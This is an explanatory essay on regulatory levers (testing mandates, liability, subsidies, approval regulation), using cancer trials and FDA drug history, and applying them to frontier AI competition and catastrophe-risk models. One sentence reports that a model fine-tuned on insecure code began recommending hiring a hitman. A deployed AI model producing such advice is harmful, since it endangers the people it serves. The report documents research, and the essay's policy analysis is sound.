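# How governments have redirected private innovation toward the public interest, and what carries over to frontier AI

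## Why private and public interests in new technology diverge

Governments can change what a company gains or loses from a new technology. They can require tests before a product goes on sale, make firms produce or publish safety data, set standards that no existing technology meets, phase a product out, pay for research that companies neglect, and make firms compensate the people they harm. Over the past century, governments have used these measures on medicines, chemicals, cars, vaccines and nuclear power. Legislators are now deciding which of them to apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a handful of companies build.

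All of these levers rest on the premise that a company following its own interest will sometimes make choices the public would not. This divergence has several causes, and a remedy for one may not address another.

### Harms, hidden quality and benefits that others capture

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than those who made the decision causing it. A factory owner who picks a cheap, dirty process keeps the saving, while the people downwind breathe the smoke. Since the smoke costs the owner nothing, the owner has reason to pick the dirty process even if it does damage worth many times the saving. Even a conscientious owner may end up picking it if a less conscientious competitor does, because customers go to whoever sells more cheaply.

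Customers are often the first to be hurt by a dangerous product, but they can avoid it only if they can tell it from a safe one. When two drugs look alike, patients will pay the same for both, so the firm that spent money on safety has higher costs but can't charge more. Customers soon learn from experience that a restaurant is bad, but they learn very little this way when the harm is rare or slow. If a drug kills one user in ten thousand, nearly every user will have found it harmless.

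Innovators also create benefits that they cannot charge for. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) gives the example of an expensive trial to find out whether a certain pattern of exercise prevents heart disease. No profit-seeking company would run it, because anyone could use the result without paying. Patents make drugs easier to charge for, yet earlier estimates cited in the paper put drug companies' share of the social value of their innovations at only 2 to 20 percent. Safety research is often more like the exercise trial than the drug, because a company that works out how to prevent a kind of accident also helps its competitors' customers if the finding spreads.

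### The direction of innovation

This suggests that firms do too little research, and they may also do the wrong research. Budish and colleagues give one of the clearest demonstrations that private incentives can skew the direction of innovation, meaning which problems research money goes to rather than how much firms and governments spend in total.

In their model, a firm takes an invention to market if EML × π ≥ c, where c is the cost of getting the product to market, π is the yearly profit under patent, and EML ("effective monopoly life") is the expected number of years of protected sales, discounted at the firm's own rate. The product is worth bringing to market for society whenever ETL × v ≥ c, where v is the yearly social value and ETL is the expected number of years of use until something better comes along, discounted at society's rate. Profit never exceeds social value and the monopoly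 never outlasts the product, so some worthwhile projects fail the firm's test. EML shrinks relative to ETL as the time to market grows, partly because impatient firms give distant profits too little weight, and partly because a patent lasts 20 years from filing and drug companies file at the moment of invention, so longer development leaves fewer years of protected sales.

The effect is visible in cancer drugs because a company usually has to show that patients live longer, which takes longest when patients are not close to death. In two prostate cancer trials published in 2011, a private company paid for a 3-year trial on advanced disease, and the US National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial on early disease. A firm that filed a patent at the start of each trial would have had 17 years of protected sales left after the first and 2 after the second, before any extension.

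The same pattern appears across the registry of US cancer trials from 1973 to 2011. Patients whose cancer had spread to distant organs, about 10 percent of whom survived five years, were eligible for nearly 12,000 trials. Patients with localized cancer, about 70 percent of whom survived that long, were eligible for about 6,000. Only around 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across 201 combinations of cancer type and stage, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7 percent fewer trials.

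The pattern could have a harmless explanation: early cancers may be scientifically harder, or dying patients may pay more. To test this, Budish and colleagues examined leukemias and lymphomas, for which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long accepted a surrogate endpoint: an early measurement, here based on blood cells and bone marrow, that predicts survival well enough to stand in for it. Trials of these drugs therefore need not wait for deaths. Among these blood cancers, longer survival was not associated with less research. Among the deadliest cancers, where trials are short even without a surrogate endpoint, blood cancers attracted about as much research as the others, which makes it hard to argue that blood cancers are simply easier to study.

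One objection is that the public also wants drugs sooner, so some preference for quick projects is proper. Comparing publicly and privately financed trials helps test whether private funders have a stronger preference. A survival rate 10 points higher was associated with 8.6 percent fewer publicly financed trials, and with a further drop of 4.4 percent among privately financed ones. The registry did not identify the sponsor of about half the trials, which weakens this test somewhat. Cruder evidence points the same way. All six drugs that the FDA had approved to prevent any cancer relied on either a surrogate endpoint or publicly financed trials.

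The paper estimates that the distortion took about 890,000 years of life from Americans diagnosed in 2003 alone, worth some $89 billion at $100,000 a year. This is a rough, back-of-the-envelope figure, which assumes that other cancers would have responded to shorter trials as the blood cancers did. The evidence that the distortion exists is much stronger than the evidence for its size, and the data cannot separate the effect of patents from the effect of impatience. Williams told MIT News that, given the incentives firms face, the result "doesn't mean that the private firms are doing anything wrong".

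The long wait comes from requiring proof that a drug works before it can be sold, so officials can influence which drugs companies look for by changing what counts as proof. Starting the patent term later is another possible remedy, though the American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) notes that some economists fear stronger patents hamper later research. Better surrogate endpoints don't raise this concern, provided that they predict survival.

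### A worked example

Suppose a firm expects to earn 100 from launching a new product, and society, including the firm, gains 150. The product has a 2 percent chance of causing a harm of 10,000. The firm would bear a tenth of this harm through lawsuits and lost sales, and other people would bear the rest. A test that costs 40 would cut the chance of harm to 0.5 percent.

If the firm skips the test, it expects to gain 100 − (2% × 1,000) = 80. If it tests, it expects to gain 100 − 40 − (0.5% × 1,000) = 55, so it skips the test. The untested launch is worth 150 − (2% × 10,000) = −50 to society, and the tested launch is worth 150 − 40 − (0.5% × 10,000) = 60. The test costs 40 and prevents an expected harm of 150, but the firm pays the full cost and would bear only 15 of that harm.

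| Rule | Firm's result without test | Firm's result with test | What the firm does | Result for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 55 | Launches untested | −50 |
| Mandatory test | No launch allowed | 55 | Tests and launches | 60 |
| Liability for the whole harm | −100 | 10 | Tests and launches | 60 |
| Subsidy of 30 for the test | 80 | 85 | Tests and launches | 60 |

The subsidy leaves society's result at 60 because it only moves money from taxpayers to the firm. Any subsidy above 25 would be enough to make the test worthwhile for the firm, because the test's price exceeds its value to the firm by 25.

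The three remedies give equal results with these numbers, but they would not if the test were less effective. Suppose it cuts the risk only to 1.8 percent. If a regulator requires it anyway, the firm spends 40 for a very small reduction in risk and still launches, because the product remains profitable. The launch is then worth −70 to society, which is worse than without the test. Under full liability, the firm would lose money whether or not it tested, so it would keep the product off the market, which is the right outcome. Liability relies on what the firm knows about its own product, while a mandate relies on what the regulator knows.

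Liability works less well when a firm cannot pay for the harm it causes. The firm tests only if it expects to bear at least 27 percent of the harm (40 divided by 150), but a company with total assets of 2,000 can bear at most a fifth of a harm of 10,000, whatever the law provides. Full liability can also deter launches that would benefit society, because the firm answers for all of the harm and collects only part of the benefit. If the test cost 55, the firm would expect to lose 5 and would give up a launch worth 45 to society as a whole. The subsidy avoids that problem at public expense, but the firm still has no reason to consider nine tenths of the harm in its other decisions.

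### The incentives of frontier AI developers

The best-known developers of frontier AI are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They build their models by running a learning algorithm that uses enormous quantities of data to adjust a network's billions of numerical settings by trial and error. No programmer writes the resulting rules, and Hadfield (2026) stresses in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* how little anyone understands them. When researchers trained a publicly available model on examples of insecure computer code, it produced insecure code, as expected, but it also began to recommend hiring a hitman to deal with a disappointing spouse.

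Hidden quality is a worse problem with frontier AI than with medicines or cars, because even the maker does not fully understand the product. Outsiders know even less, because university researchers cannot rebuild the largest models and experiment with how they were trained, the way an engineer can buy a car and take it apart. Hadfield observes that most of what governments and the public know about these models is what the companies have chosen to disclose. Kolt (2024) adds that AI companies underinvest in safety because they are under pressure to outdo each other's models and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm their models cause.

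Two theoretical papers from late 2026 make that claim more exact. They come to rather different conclusions about competition.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides an AI model and several competing businesses that build it into their services, such as travel agencies with a customer chatbot. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each business separately over a fee. Each business may then add its own safety training before they all compete for customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the travel agency faces the fines or damage to its reputation. The provider bears none of this harm directly and cares about safety only because a safer model earns it a higher fee.

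The agencies spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. Fewer accidents lower an agency's costs and help it take sales from rivals, so each spends partly to gain at the others' expense. The provider's spending benefits every agency, but the provider gets only part of that value in bargaining, so it may spend too little. The agencies would gain as a group from paying it to spend more, but none does because each negotiates alone.

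In this model, minimum safety rules for either party never lower total safety. Fines for accidents raise it, as do subsidies for whichever party is investing at the margin. Rules that are too strict can drive the provider out of the market or lead businesses to do without AI. However, Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement. The analysis also excludes catastrophes and covers only everyday failures such as toxic language and unqualified advice, which more training data can reduce.

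*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) analyzes a setting in which each of three AI companies decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Faster work brings profits sooner and improves the odds of winning a commercial prize for leadership. It also raises the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three companies' stakes, whichever of them caused it.

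In the model, a company accepts a month's delay only if the delay reduces the accumulated hazard by at least a certain threshold. If one rule bound all three companies and served their joint interest, they would count the full hazard, and the threshold would equal the loss from waiting, which the paper sets at 0.25 percent a month. A company acting on its own counts only a third of the hazard it adds, so its threshold is three times as high, at 0.75 percent. Competition adds another 7.5 percentage points, because a month's delay gives rivals an advantage. The total, roughly 8.3 percent, is 33 times the threshold under the common rule. The companies then take 18 months to get through the critical period, from AI that automates programming to AI that outdoes human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and a 6 percent chance under the common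 rule.

These numbers illustrate a scenario and are not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest at whatever level would make companies race that fast. The contest's large role is therefore partly built into the method. With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the racing hurdle falls to about 7 times the common one, and if that chance is below about 12 percent, the method produces no such race.

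The finding that a company achieves little by slowing down alone holds up better. When one company slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only partly, and the risk falls by 27 percent as much as it would under the common rule. Extra safety work is also partly offset, because companies respond by racing harder. If every company raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. Gan therefore expects little effect on speed from the accord that five AI developers and the chip maker Nvidia signed at the White House in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on pace.

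Competition makes travel agencies safer in one paper and frontier developers more reckless in the other, because the two kinds of firm bear different shares of the harm from an accident. A travel agency bears the loss from its own accidents, so it can use safety to beat its rivals. A frontier developer keeps the benefit of being ahead but shares the damage with everyone else. Even the common rule in Gan accounts only for the companies' potential losses, not those of the rest of humanity. Neither paper tests its predictions against the conduct of real companies.

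Rivalry also changes the worked example. Suppose testing takes time and a competitor uses the delay to capture 20 of the firm's 100. Under full liability, the careful firm now expects −10 and abandons the launch, even though the 20 has only moved to the competitor and society has lost nothing. A testing mandate that binds both firms removes this penalty for being careful, since neither can gain an advantage by skipping the test.

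### What a historical case can show

A past policy is a much more useful precedent for AI if a comparison shows that a particular mechanism changed what firms did, and if we can state the conditions it worked under and look for them elsewhere. People debating AI mostly choose precedents by resemblance, likening AI to nuclear weapons because they see it as dangerous, or to drugs because they see it as opaque. Resemblance is weak evidence that a policy will carry over, because two technologies can be alike in many respects and differ in the one that made the policy work.

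The cancer study meets that standard because it identifies a mechanism (time to market), a comparison (blood cancers with other cancers), and a condition (an early measurement that reliably predicts the outcome people care about). These can be applied to AI without assuming that a model resembles a leukemia drug. The question is whether any quick test predicts a model's real-world harm as well as a blood count predicts survival. If none does, a rule that rewards good results on quick tests will lead developers to direct their effort toward the tests.

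The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examine the comparison with nuclear weapons in the same way in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Controls on the spread of these weapons required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. They were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to make or hide. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck, because the main techniques are public and competitors catch up with the leading models within months. This is open to dispute, since advanced chips are physical objects and governments already restrict their export. Evidence can settle whether AI has a physical bottleneck, which makes that a more useful question than how much AI is like a bomb.

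A subtler problem is that the famous regimes are the ones that lasted. If governments tried ten schemes and dropped six that failed, a scholar who studied only the other four would conclude that regulation always works. The essay includes an example of a regime that did not last. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory back doors, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible. A regime can also last because it suits the industry it oversees, so survival is a poor guide to merit. Even regimes that work can cause losses that leave no trace, such as cancer drugs that nobody developed.

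### Is AI a normal technology?

This experience may not apply to transformative AI at all. Hadfield argued in February 2026 that it is not a "normal technology" that governments can regulate effectively "just through normal legal methods". If AI develops as its builders expect, it will change how firms and governments make economic decisions, disrupt courts and regulators, and introduce autonomous agents into the economy that are not yet subject to any legal system. Ordinary rules about what a product may do also depend on officials being able to see who is making what, which they largely cannot do with frontier models.

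Hadfield argues that governments must first build the institutions that would make rules for AI workable. She proposes national registers of frontier models and of AI agents, and markets in which private companies develop and sell regulatory services. Developers would tell the government confidentially how they trained and tested a model and what risks they know of, and businesses could not lawfully buy an unregistered model. Much of this is borrowed from existing practice, since cars, pesticides, medical devices and securities offerings all have to be registered. The claim that AI is abnormal therefore leaves plenty of room for precedent, though in designing institutions rather than in writing the rules themselves.

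The opposing view takes its name from Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word doesn't mean minor. They expect people and organizations to adapt slowly, which leaves time to respond, and they believe that drastic measures premised on uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters worse. In a 2026 essay for the same institute, they object in particular to measures that restrict companies because of predicted harm, burden toolmakers for what criminals do, or bypass the legislature. They would instead build resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. When worms began to spread across the internet, the response was better patching, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws, rather than restrictions on access to computers.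 They recommend guarding against biological attack by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

The two sides have since moved closer. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, say that advanced AI is transformative and that existing institutions need serious reform, which Hadfield could agree with.

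They still disagree about where to intervene. In the worked example, testing lowers the 2 percent chance of harm, while resilience reduces the size of that harm, which is 10,000. If better defenses cut it to 2,000, the untested launch would be worth 110 to society and the tested one 100, so compulsory testing would waste money. If defenses can do little, the test is still well worth its cost. The case for resilience is strongest for misuse, where an attacker still has to obtain materials or break into a system. The 2026 essay's argument is based almost entirely on misuse, and it covers harm that begins with the model itself much less. Resilience also depends on governments that can fund and coordinate defenses across hospitals, schools and power grids, which Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say the US federal government has so far done poorly.

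## Proof of safety and effectiveness before sale: medicines

Governments have taken compulsory testing furthest in medicine. Under approval regulation, a firm must test a product and get a regulator's permission, based on the results, before proceeding. The United States built this system for drugs in three steps between 1906 and 1962. Each step shifted more of the burden of proof from the government, which once had to show that a drug was dangerous, to the firm, which now has to show that it is safe.

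### Three laws

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 regulated labeling. According to the AI Now Institute's history of the FDA, a firm whose drug departed from the standard form had to say so on the label. Firms did not have to test their products if they labeled them honestly.

In 1937 an American manufacturer began selling sulfanilamide, an early antibiotic, as a cherry-flavored liquid meant especially for children. Sulfanilamide does not dissolve in water or alcohol, so the firm dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a common ingredient of antifreeze, and more than a hundred people died. The law required no trials in animals or people, and the firm sold the elixir without any, according to The University of Chicago Magazine's *Keeping watch* (2026).

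The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required firms to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. If the FDA did not act within 60 days, the firm could start selling the drug (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978, *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*).

This law was strong enough to keep the sedative thalidomide off the American market. The FDA received the application in September 1960 and assigned it to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the agency a month earlier. Her colleagues found discrepancies between the original German studies and their English translations, and Kelsey found that many of the clinical reports were closer to testimonials than to science. She kept asking for better evidence, although the company wrote and telephoned as often as three times a week. Meanwhile, the drug caused severe deformities, including missing limbs,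 in thousands of babies in Canada, Britain and West Germany (McNeill 2017, *The Woman Who Stood Between America and a Generation of 'Thalidomide Babies'*).

Congress responded to thalidomide with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, which were mostly about other concerns. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on drug companies that charged high prices for new drugs of doubtful value, and thalidomide gave his cause the support it had lacked. The amendments required a firm to prove that a drug worked as claimed, as well as that it was safe. Before testing a drug on people, the firm had to submit its animal results and its plan for the trials, which the FDA could change or stop. The amendments also ended automatic approval, so a drug stayed off the market if the FDA did nothing.

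### One drug's path

Merck's painkiller Vioxx went through the FDA's process for testing new drugs and still did great harm. Merck first had to file an investigational new drug application, which is a request to begin testing in humans. A firm may start if the FDA does not object within 30 days. In Phase I, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, to learn what dose they can tolerate. In Phase II, they give it to up to several hundred patients to see whether it appears to work. In Phase III, they randomly assign hundreds or thousands of patients to receive either the drug or, for comparison, a placebo or an existing treatment. Random assignment leaves the drug and chance as the only likely explanations for a difference between the groups.

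The firm then submits everything in a new drug application. FDA physicians and statisticians examine the data, and the agency approves the drug for particular uses, rejects it, or asks for more evidence. The FDA approved Vioxx in 1999 for osteoarthritis and other painful conditions.

Drug companies themselves reject most drugs, long before the FDA has to decide on them. Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, traced 16,723 compounds tested in people and found that firms had submitted only 2,789 of them, about 17 percent, for approval. The firms had abandoned the rest or left their status unresolved.

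After approval, the FDA collects reports of side effects and can require new warnings. These reports work well for detecting unusual injuries but poorly for detecting an increase in common ones, because a doctor whose elderly patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect a painkiller. The decisive evidence against Vioxx came from another controlled trial, in patients with colon polyps. Those taking the drug had twice as many heart attacks and strokes as the control group, and Merck withdrew it in September 2004. David Graham, an FDA epidemiologist, estimated in a controversial memorandum that the use of Vioxx instead of similar drugs had caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths.

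Vioxx was an extreme case, but regulators often learn more about a drug's risks after approving it. In a government sample of drugs approved from 1976 to 1985, half later needed serious changes to their labels.

### How a veto changes research

In the worked example, the firm skipped a test that cost 40 because it was worth only 15 to the firm. If a regulator can veto sales, the firm must run the test to earn anything. Carpenter and Ting model how firms respond when they know more about their products than the regulator does.

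Suppose a drug's quality is the chance that any one trial of it succeeds, and the regulator will accept an expected quality of 32 percent or more. The firm privately knows whether its drug is strong, as if it had already succeeded in 3 trials out of 10, or weak, as if it had succeeded in 2 out of 10. Both fall short at first. One success lifts the strong drug to 4 out of 11, or 36 percent, which is good enough. It lifts the weak drug only to 3 out of 11, or 27 percent, so the weak drug needs a second success to reach 33 percent. (The numbers are illustrative, but they follow the model's rules.)

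The regulator sees the trial results but not what the firm knew beforehand. If it approved every drug with one successful trial, firms with weak drugs would apply too, and if it refused them all, it would lose the strong ones. Unless strong drugs are common, its best policy can be to approve a drug with one success only some of the time, so that a firm with a weak drug does no better by applying at once than by running another trial. Firms with strong drugs then tend to apply early, while those with weak drugs test further or give up. This lets the regulator approve acceptable drugs from a group it would reject if it had to decide on them all together. It still makes mistakes, mainly because it can deter firms with the worst drugs but cannot reliably screen out drugs just below the standard.

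Firms also have to produce evidence the regulator accepts. Since the FDA reviews trial plans in advance, a company that prefers its own methods risks spending years on a trial the agency won't accept. This requirement can distort research as well as improve it. Budish and colleagues found a skew in research toward late-stage cancers, which came largely from the need to show longer survival.

The model's firm has only one product, so the model leaves out another likely pressure. A real drug company will submit its next drug to the same agency, and reviewers who catch it hiding a bad result may doubt everything else it submits. Large companies with many drugs in development have the most to lose. They may also receive favorable treatment for reasons other than regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) shows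 how this can happen when a regulator learns from experience and responds to political pressure.

The evidence for the 2007 model is mixed. It predicts that after long development, the FDA will wrongly approve more drugs from small firms, because the agency takes a small firm's willingness to keep paying for trials as a sign of confidence. Among large and mid-sized firms whose drugs had spent more than ten years in testing, the more experienced firms did have fewer drugs withdrawn in other rich countries. The model predicts the reverse when development is short, but the only statistically significant support for that came from a group of 18 drugs. Every drug in the data was subject to the FDA's veto, so the comparison cannot show how much testing firms would have done without it.

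The cost of testing also affects who can innovate. Grabowski and Vernon (1977), in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that tighter regulation had raised the cost and risk of developing drugs, and that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational companies. But a credible approval can also make buyers more willing to try something new. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009), in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, model this benefit, which matters most where buyers cannot judge quality for themselves.

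### What the effectiveness rule removed

The 1962 law also applied to drugs already on sale, and the resulting review is the best evidence of what the older rules had allowed onto the market. The FDA had the National Academy of Sciences evaluate more than 3,400 drugs approved for safety alone between 1938 and 1962 (FDA, *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*). By 1984 the agency had found about 2,225 of them effective for at least one use, according to an answer to Congress quoted in FDA Law Blog's *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*. Wikipedia's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation* lists 1,051 of 3,443 drugs as not effective and 167 as still pending.

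Nearly a third of the products failed. These drugs lacked substantial evidence of effectiveness, though some may have worked. But a drug passed if the evidence supported just one of its claimed uses, and the products had more than 16,000 claimed uses among them.

The review took so long partly because old drugs could stay on the market until the FDA finished its case, whereas a new drug can't be sold until the FDA approves it. In May 2026, the agency issued its final decision on one group of hormone combinations, in a proceeding that began in 1976. A few other proceedings, including one on amphetamines, are still open.

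### The drugs that never appeared

Against the removal of useless drugs stands the loss of useful ones that companies never developed. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, made the best-known attempt to measure it. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities a year from 1951 to 1962, and only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. (A new chemical entity is a drug with a single active chemical that nobody has sold before.)

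Peltzman estimated what would have happened without the law by fitting an equation to data from the 15 years up to 1962. The equation predicted the number of new drugs from the volume of prescriptions, spending on physicians, and the number of drugs already developed. For the years after 1962, it predicted 41 new drugs a year, about 25 more than companies introduced. Peltzman attributed the whole gap to the amendments.

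Peltzman then compared the value of the missing drugs with the money that patients no longer wasted on useless ones. He assumed that doctors and patients would discover within four years if a drug did not work, and would stop using it. The new drugs of 1960 to 1962 held 8.3 percent of their markets after one year and the same share after four. Because their share had not fallen, Peltzman put the waste at $0.4 million in a drug cohort's first year, compared with benefits of $43 million. He estimated that the amendments cost consumers a net total of roughly $330 million to $420 million a year, equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on drug purchases. He described these figures as orders of magnitude, and they leave out any gain in safety.

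Waste of about 1 percent is hard to reconcile with a review that failed nearly a third of older products. Part of the difference is that the two studies counted different things. Peltzman's main calculation covered only new chemical entities, and before 1962 companies introduced about seven times as many combinations and duplicates of existing drugs. But the assumption about learning is also weak. Many patients recover without treatment, and a doctor sees too few cases to separate a drug's effect from luck, so a drug can sell steadily even when nobody can tell whether it works. Researchers run controlled trials for this reason.

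Peltzman's evidence from hospitals is harder to dismiss, since their drug committees should be less easily fooled than ordinary doctors. The committees came round to the doctors' choices, but more slowly. A year after launch, new drugs from the period before 1962 had 14 percent of sales outside hospitals but less than 6 percent inside them. By the fourth year, the hospital share had doubled to nearly 12 percent. The first-year gap alone would suggest that ordinary doctors had fallen for advertising.

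Peltzman's estimate of 25 missing drugs a year counts the effects of everything else that changed after 1962 as effects of the law. Grabowski and colleagues list several other possible reasons for the decline in new drugs. Researchers may have used up the easier discoveries of the 1950s. Better science had made safety testing more expensive, and companies might have adopted such testing without the law. Thalidomide had frightened doctors and drug makers. The economist Stanley Lebergott argued that firms would have investigated fewer venturesome drugs even if the FDA had done nothing.

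Britain had access to the same science as the United States, and thalidomide harmed far more babies there, but it did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. British research also produced fewer new drugs during the 1960s, despite rising spending, so the American amendments probably do not explain the whole American decline, though they do seem to explain much of it. By Peltzman's figures, the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971. That is a relative fall of 54 percent, compared with the equation's estimate of a 66 percent fall due to the law in those years. The British comparison may understate the law's effect, because British firms also developed drugs for sale in America.

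FDA officials replied at first that the decline was an illusion, since the number of important new drugs had held steady. Sales figures don't support this. Grabowski and colleagues calculate that drugs introduced from 1957 to 1961 made up 20 percent of prescription drug sales at the end of that period, compared with 5.5 percent for drugs introduced from 1967 to 1971. New drugs' share of sales fell slightly more than their number, when it should have fallen much less if companies had dropped only drugs that hardly anyone needed.

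Later critics focused more on delay, because most drugs that other countries approve eventually reach American patients. The usual example is beta-blockers, which reduce the heart's workload. William Wardell, a physician and critic of the FDA, estimated that the late arrival of one, alprenolol, caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting call this plausible, but they note that the estimate was not based on a rigorous statistical method and that they know of no study that has confirmed or refuted it.

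The value of speed was much easier to see during the pandemic. In *Peltzman Revisited*, Mulligan finds that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits for health and the economy. He also argues that delay makes people less safe, because those waiting for an approved treatment turn to untested remedies outside the FDA's control. This is good evidence that faster decisions can be very valuable in an emergency, but weaker evidence that regulators should relax the standard for ordinary drugs.

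### Two kinds of error

A regulator can approve a drug that does not work (a Type I error) or reject one that does (a Type II error). For a trial of a given size, reducing the risk of one error increases the risk of the other.

Officials have reason to worry more about wrongly approving a drug than about wrongly withholding one. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* argues that they take little blame for withholding a useful drug, except when patients are organized and vocal, as in the AIDS epidemic. The victims of a harmful drug can be identified and can appear before Congress, but when someone dies for lack of an unapproved drug, the family has usually never heard of it.

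How cautious should a regulator be? The usual convention is to design a trial so that a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing and an effective one has a chance of about 80 percent. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, argue that no single convention can suit every disease. They look for the trial size and passing mark that minimize

expected harm = ½ × N × (c₁ × α + c₂ × β) + harm during the trial.

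Here N is the number of patients with the disease, α is the chance that a useless drug passes, and β is the chance that an effective drug fails. c₁ is the harm to each patient from a useless drug's side effects, and c₂ is the harm to each patient from going without an effective drug. The ½ comes from assuming that the drug is as likely to work as not. A larger trial makes both errors less likely, but it exposes more people to a drug that may be useless and, if the drug works, delays it for everyone else.

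The paper measures harm on a scale from 0, for full health, to 1, for death. Using national data on illness and death, it sets the harm of approving a useless drug, c₁, at 0.07 for every disease. The harm of rejecting an effective drug, c₂, ranges from 0.04 for chronic kidney disease to 0.71 for pancreatic cancer. Once the trial size is fixed, the best rule is to approve a drug if the trial result is at least c₁/c₂ times as likely with an effective drug as with a useless one. For pancreatic cancer, a wrong rejection does about ten times as much harm as a wrong approval, so c₁/c₂ is about 0.1. Under this rule, the regulator should approve a pancreatic cancer drug even if the result is nearly ten times as likely with a useless drug as with an effective one.

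| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Patients in each half of the trial | Chance that a useless drug passes | Chance that an effective drug passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 98.8% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 98.7% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% | 98.5% |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% | 98.4% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% | 98.2% |
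| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 98.2% |

The final version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. By these estimates, the usual 2.5 percent threshold is far too strict for the deadliest diseases and somewhat too lax for milder ones.

The principle that the standard should depend on what patients stand to lose is convincing, but the exact thresholds are sensitive to the assumptions behind them. Severity is averaged over everyone with a disease, so the threshold for an advanced prostate cancer drug should be much looser than the one in the table. The assumption that a drug is as likely to work as not matters even more. If only one candidate in ten worked, and the pancreatic cancer trial stayed the same size, the optimal chance of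 approving an ineffective drug would fall from 28 percent to about 9 percent.

Carpenter and Ting's argument applies here because the odds that a submitted drug works also depend on the threshold itself. If firms know that more than a quarter of useless drugs will pass, they will submit weaker candidates, and those odds will fall. A threshold that is best for today's candidates may therefore be too lenient for the ones firms would submit under it.

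### The FDA's changes in 2025 and 2026

Since the 1960s, the FDA had usually expected two pivotal trials, the large trials on which an approval mainly rests. In February 2026, Vinay Prasad, who ran the agency's center for vaccines and other biological products, and Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, announced a change in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. One trial would normally be enough if other evidence supported it, such as laboratory work on how the drug acts or results from related drugs.

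The announcement changed policy but not the law. In 1997, Congress had already allowed approval based on one trial with confirmatory evidence (Gibson Dunn, *One and Done*), and the FDA had often used that power for cancer and rare diseases. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that the number of studies supporting an approval had declined steadily, with one being the most common number from 2017 on.

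Prasad and Makary acknowledge that a second trial cuts the chance that a useless drug passes from 250 in 10,000 to about 6 in 10,000. But they argue that companies now understand biology well enough that they seldom test inert substances, and that a second trial doesn't fix a poor comparison group or a badly chosen outcome. A pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million and can take years. They expect the change to bring more drugs to market sooner, and reviewers to examine the one remaining trial more closely.

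Whether this is right depends mostly on how many of the drugs that reach the final stage work. Suppose each trial passes 90 percent of effective drugs and 2.5 percent of useless ones. If half the drugs tested work, fewer than 3 percent of those approved after one trial will be useless, and a second trial would mainly reject good drugs. If only one in ten works, 20 percent of those approved after one trial will be useless, compared with less than 1 percent after two. Good supporting evidence would lower the 20 percent, so the new policy relies heavily on the quality of that evidence.

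Prasad and Makary's main example is imatinib, a leukemia drug approved in 2001 based on blood counts. Its effect on survival was so large that it shows up in national death rates. But a drug that good would almost certainly have passed a second trial too, so we can learn little from it about drugs with modest effects, whose positive trial results are much more likely to be due to chance. Prasad and Makary do say that the FDA may still ask for more trials when a drug's mechanism is unclear or when a trial measures only a surrogate outcome.

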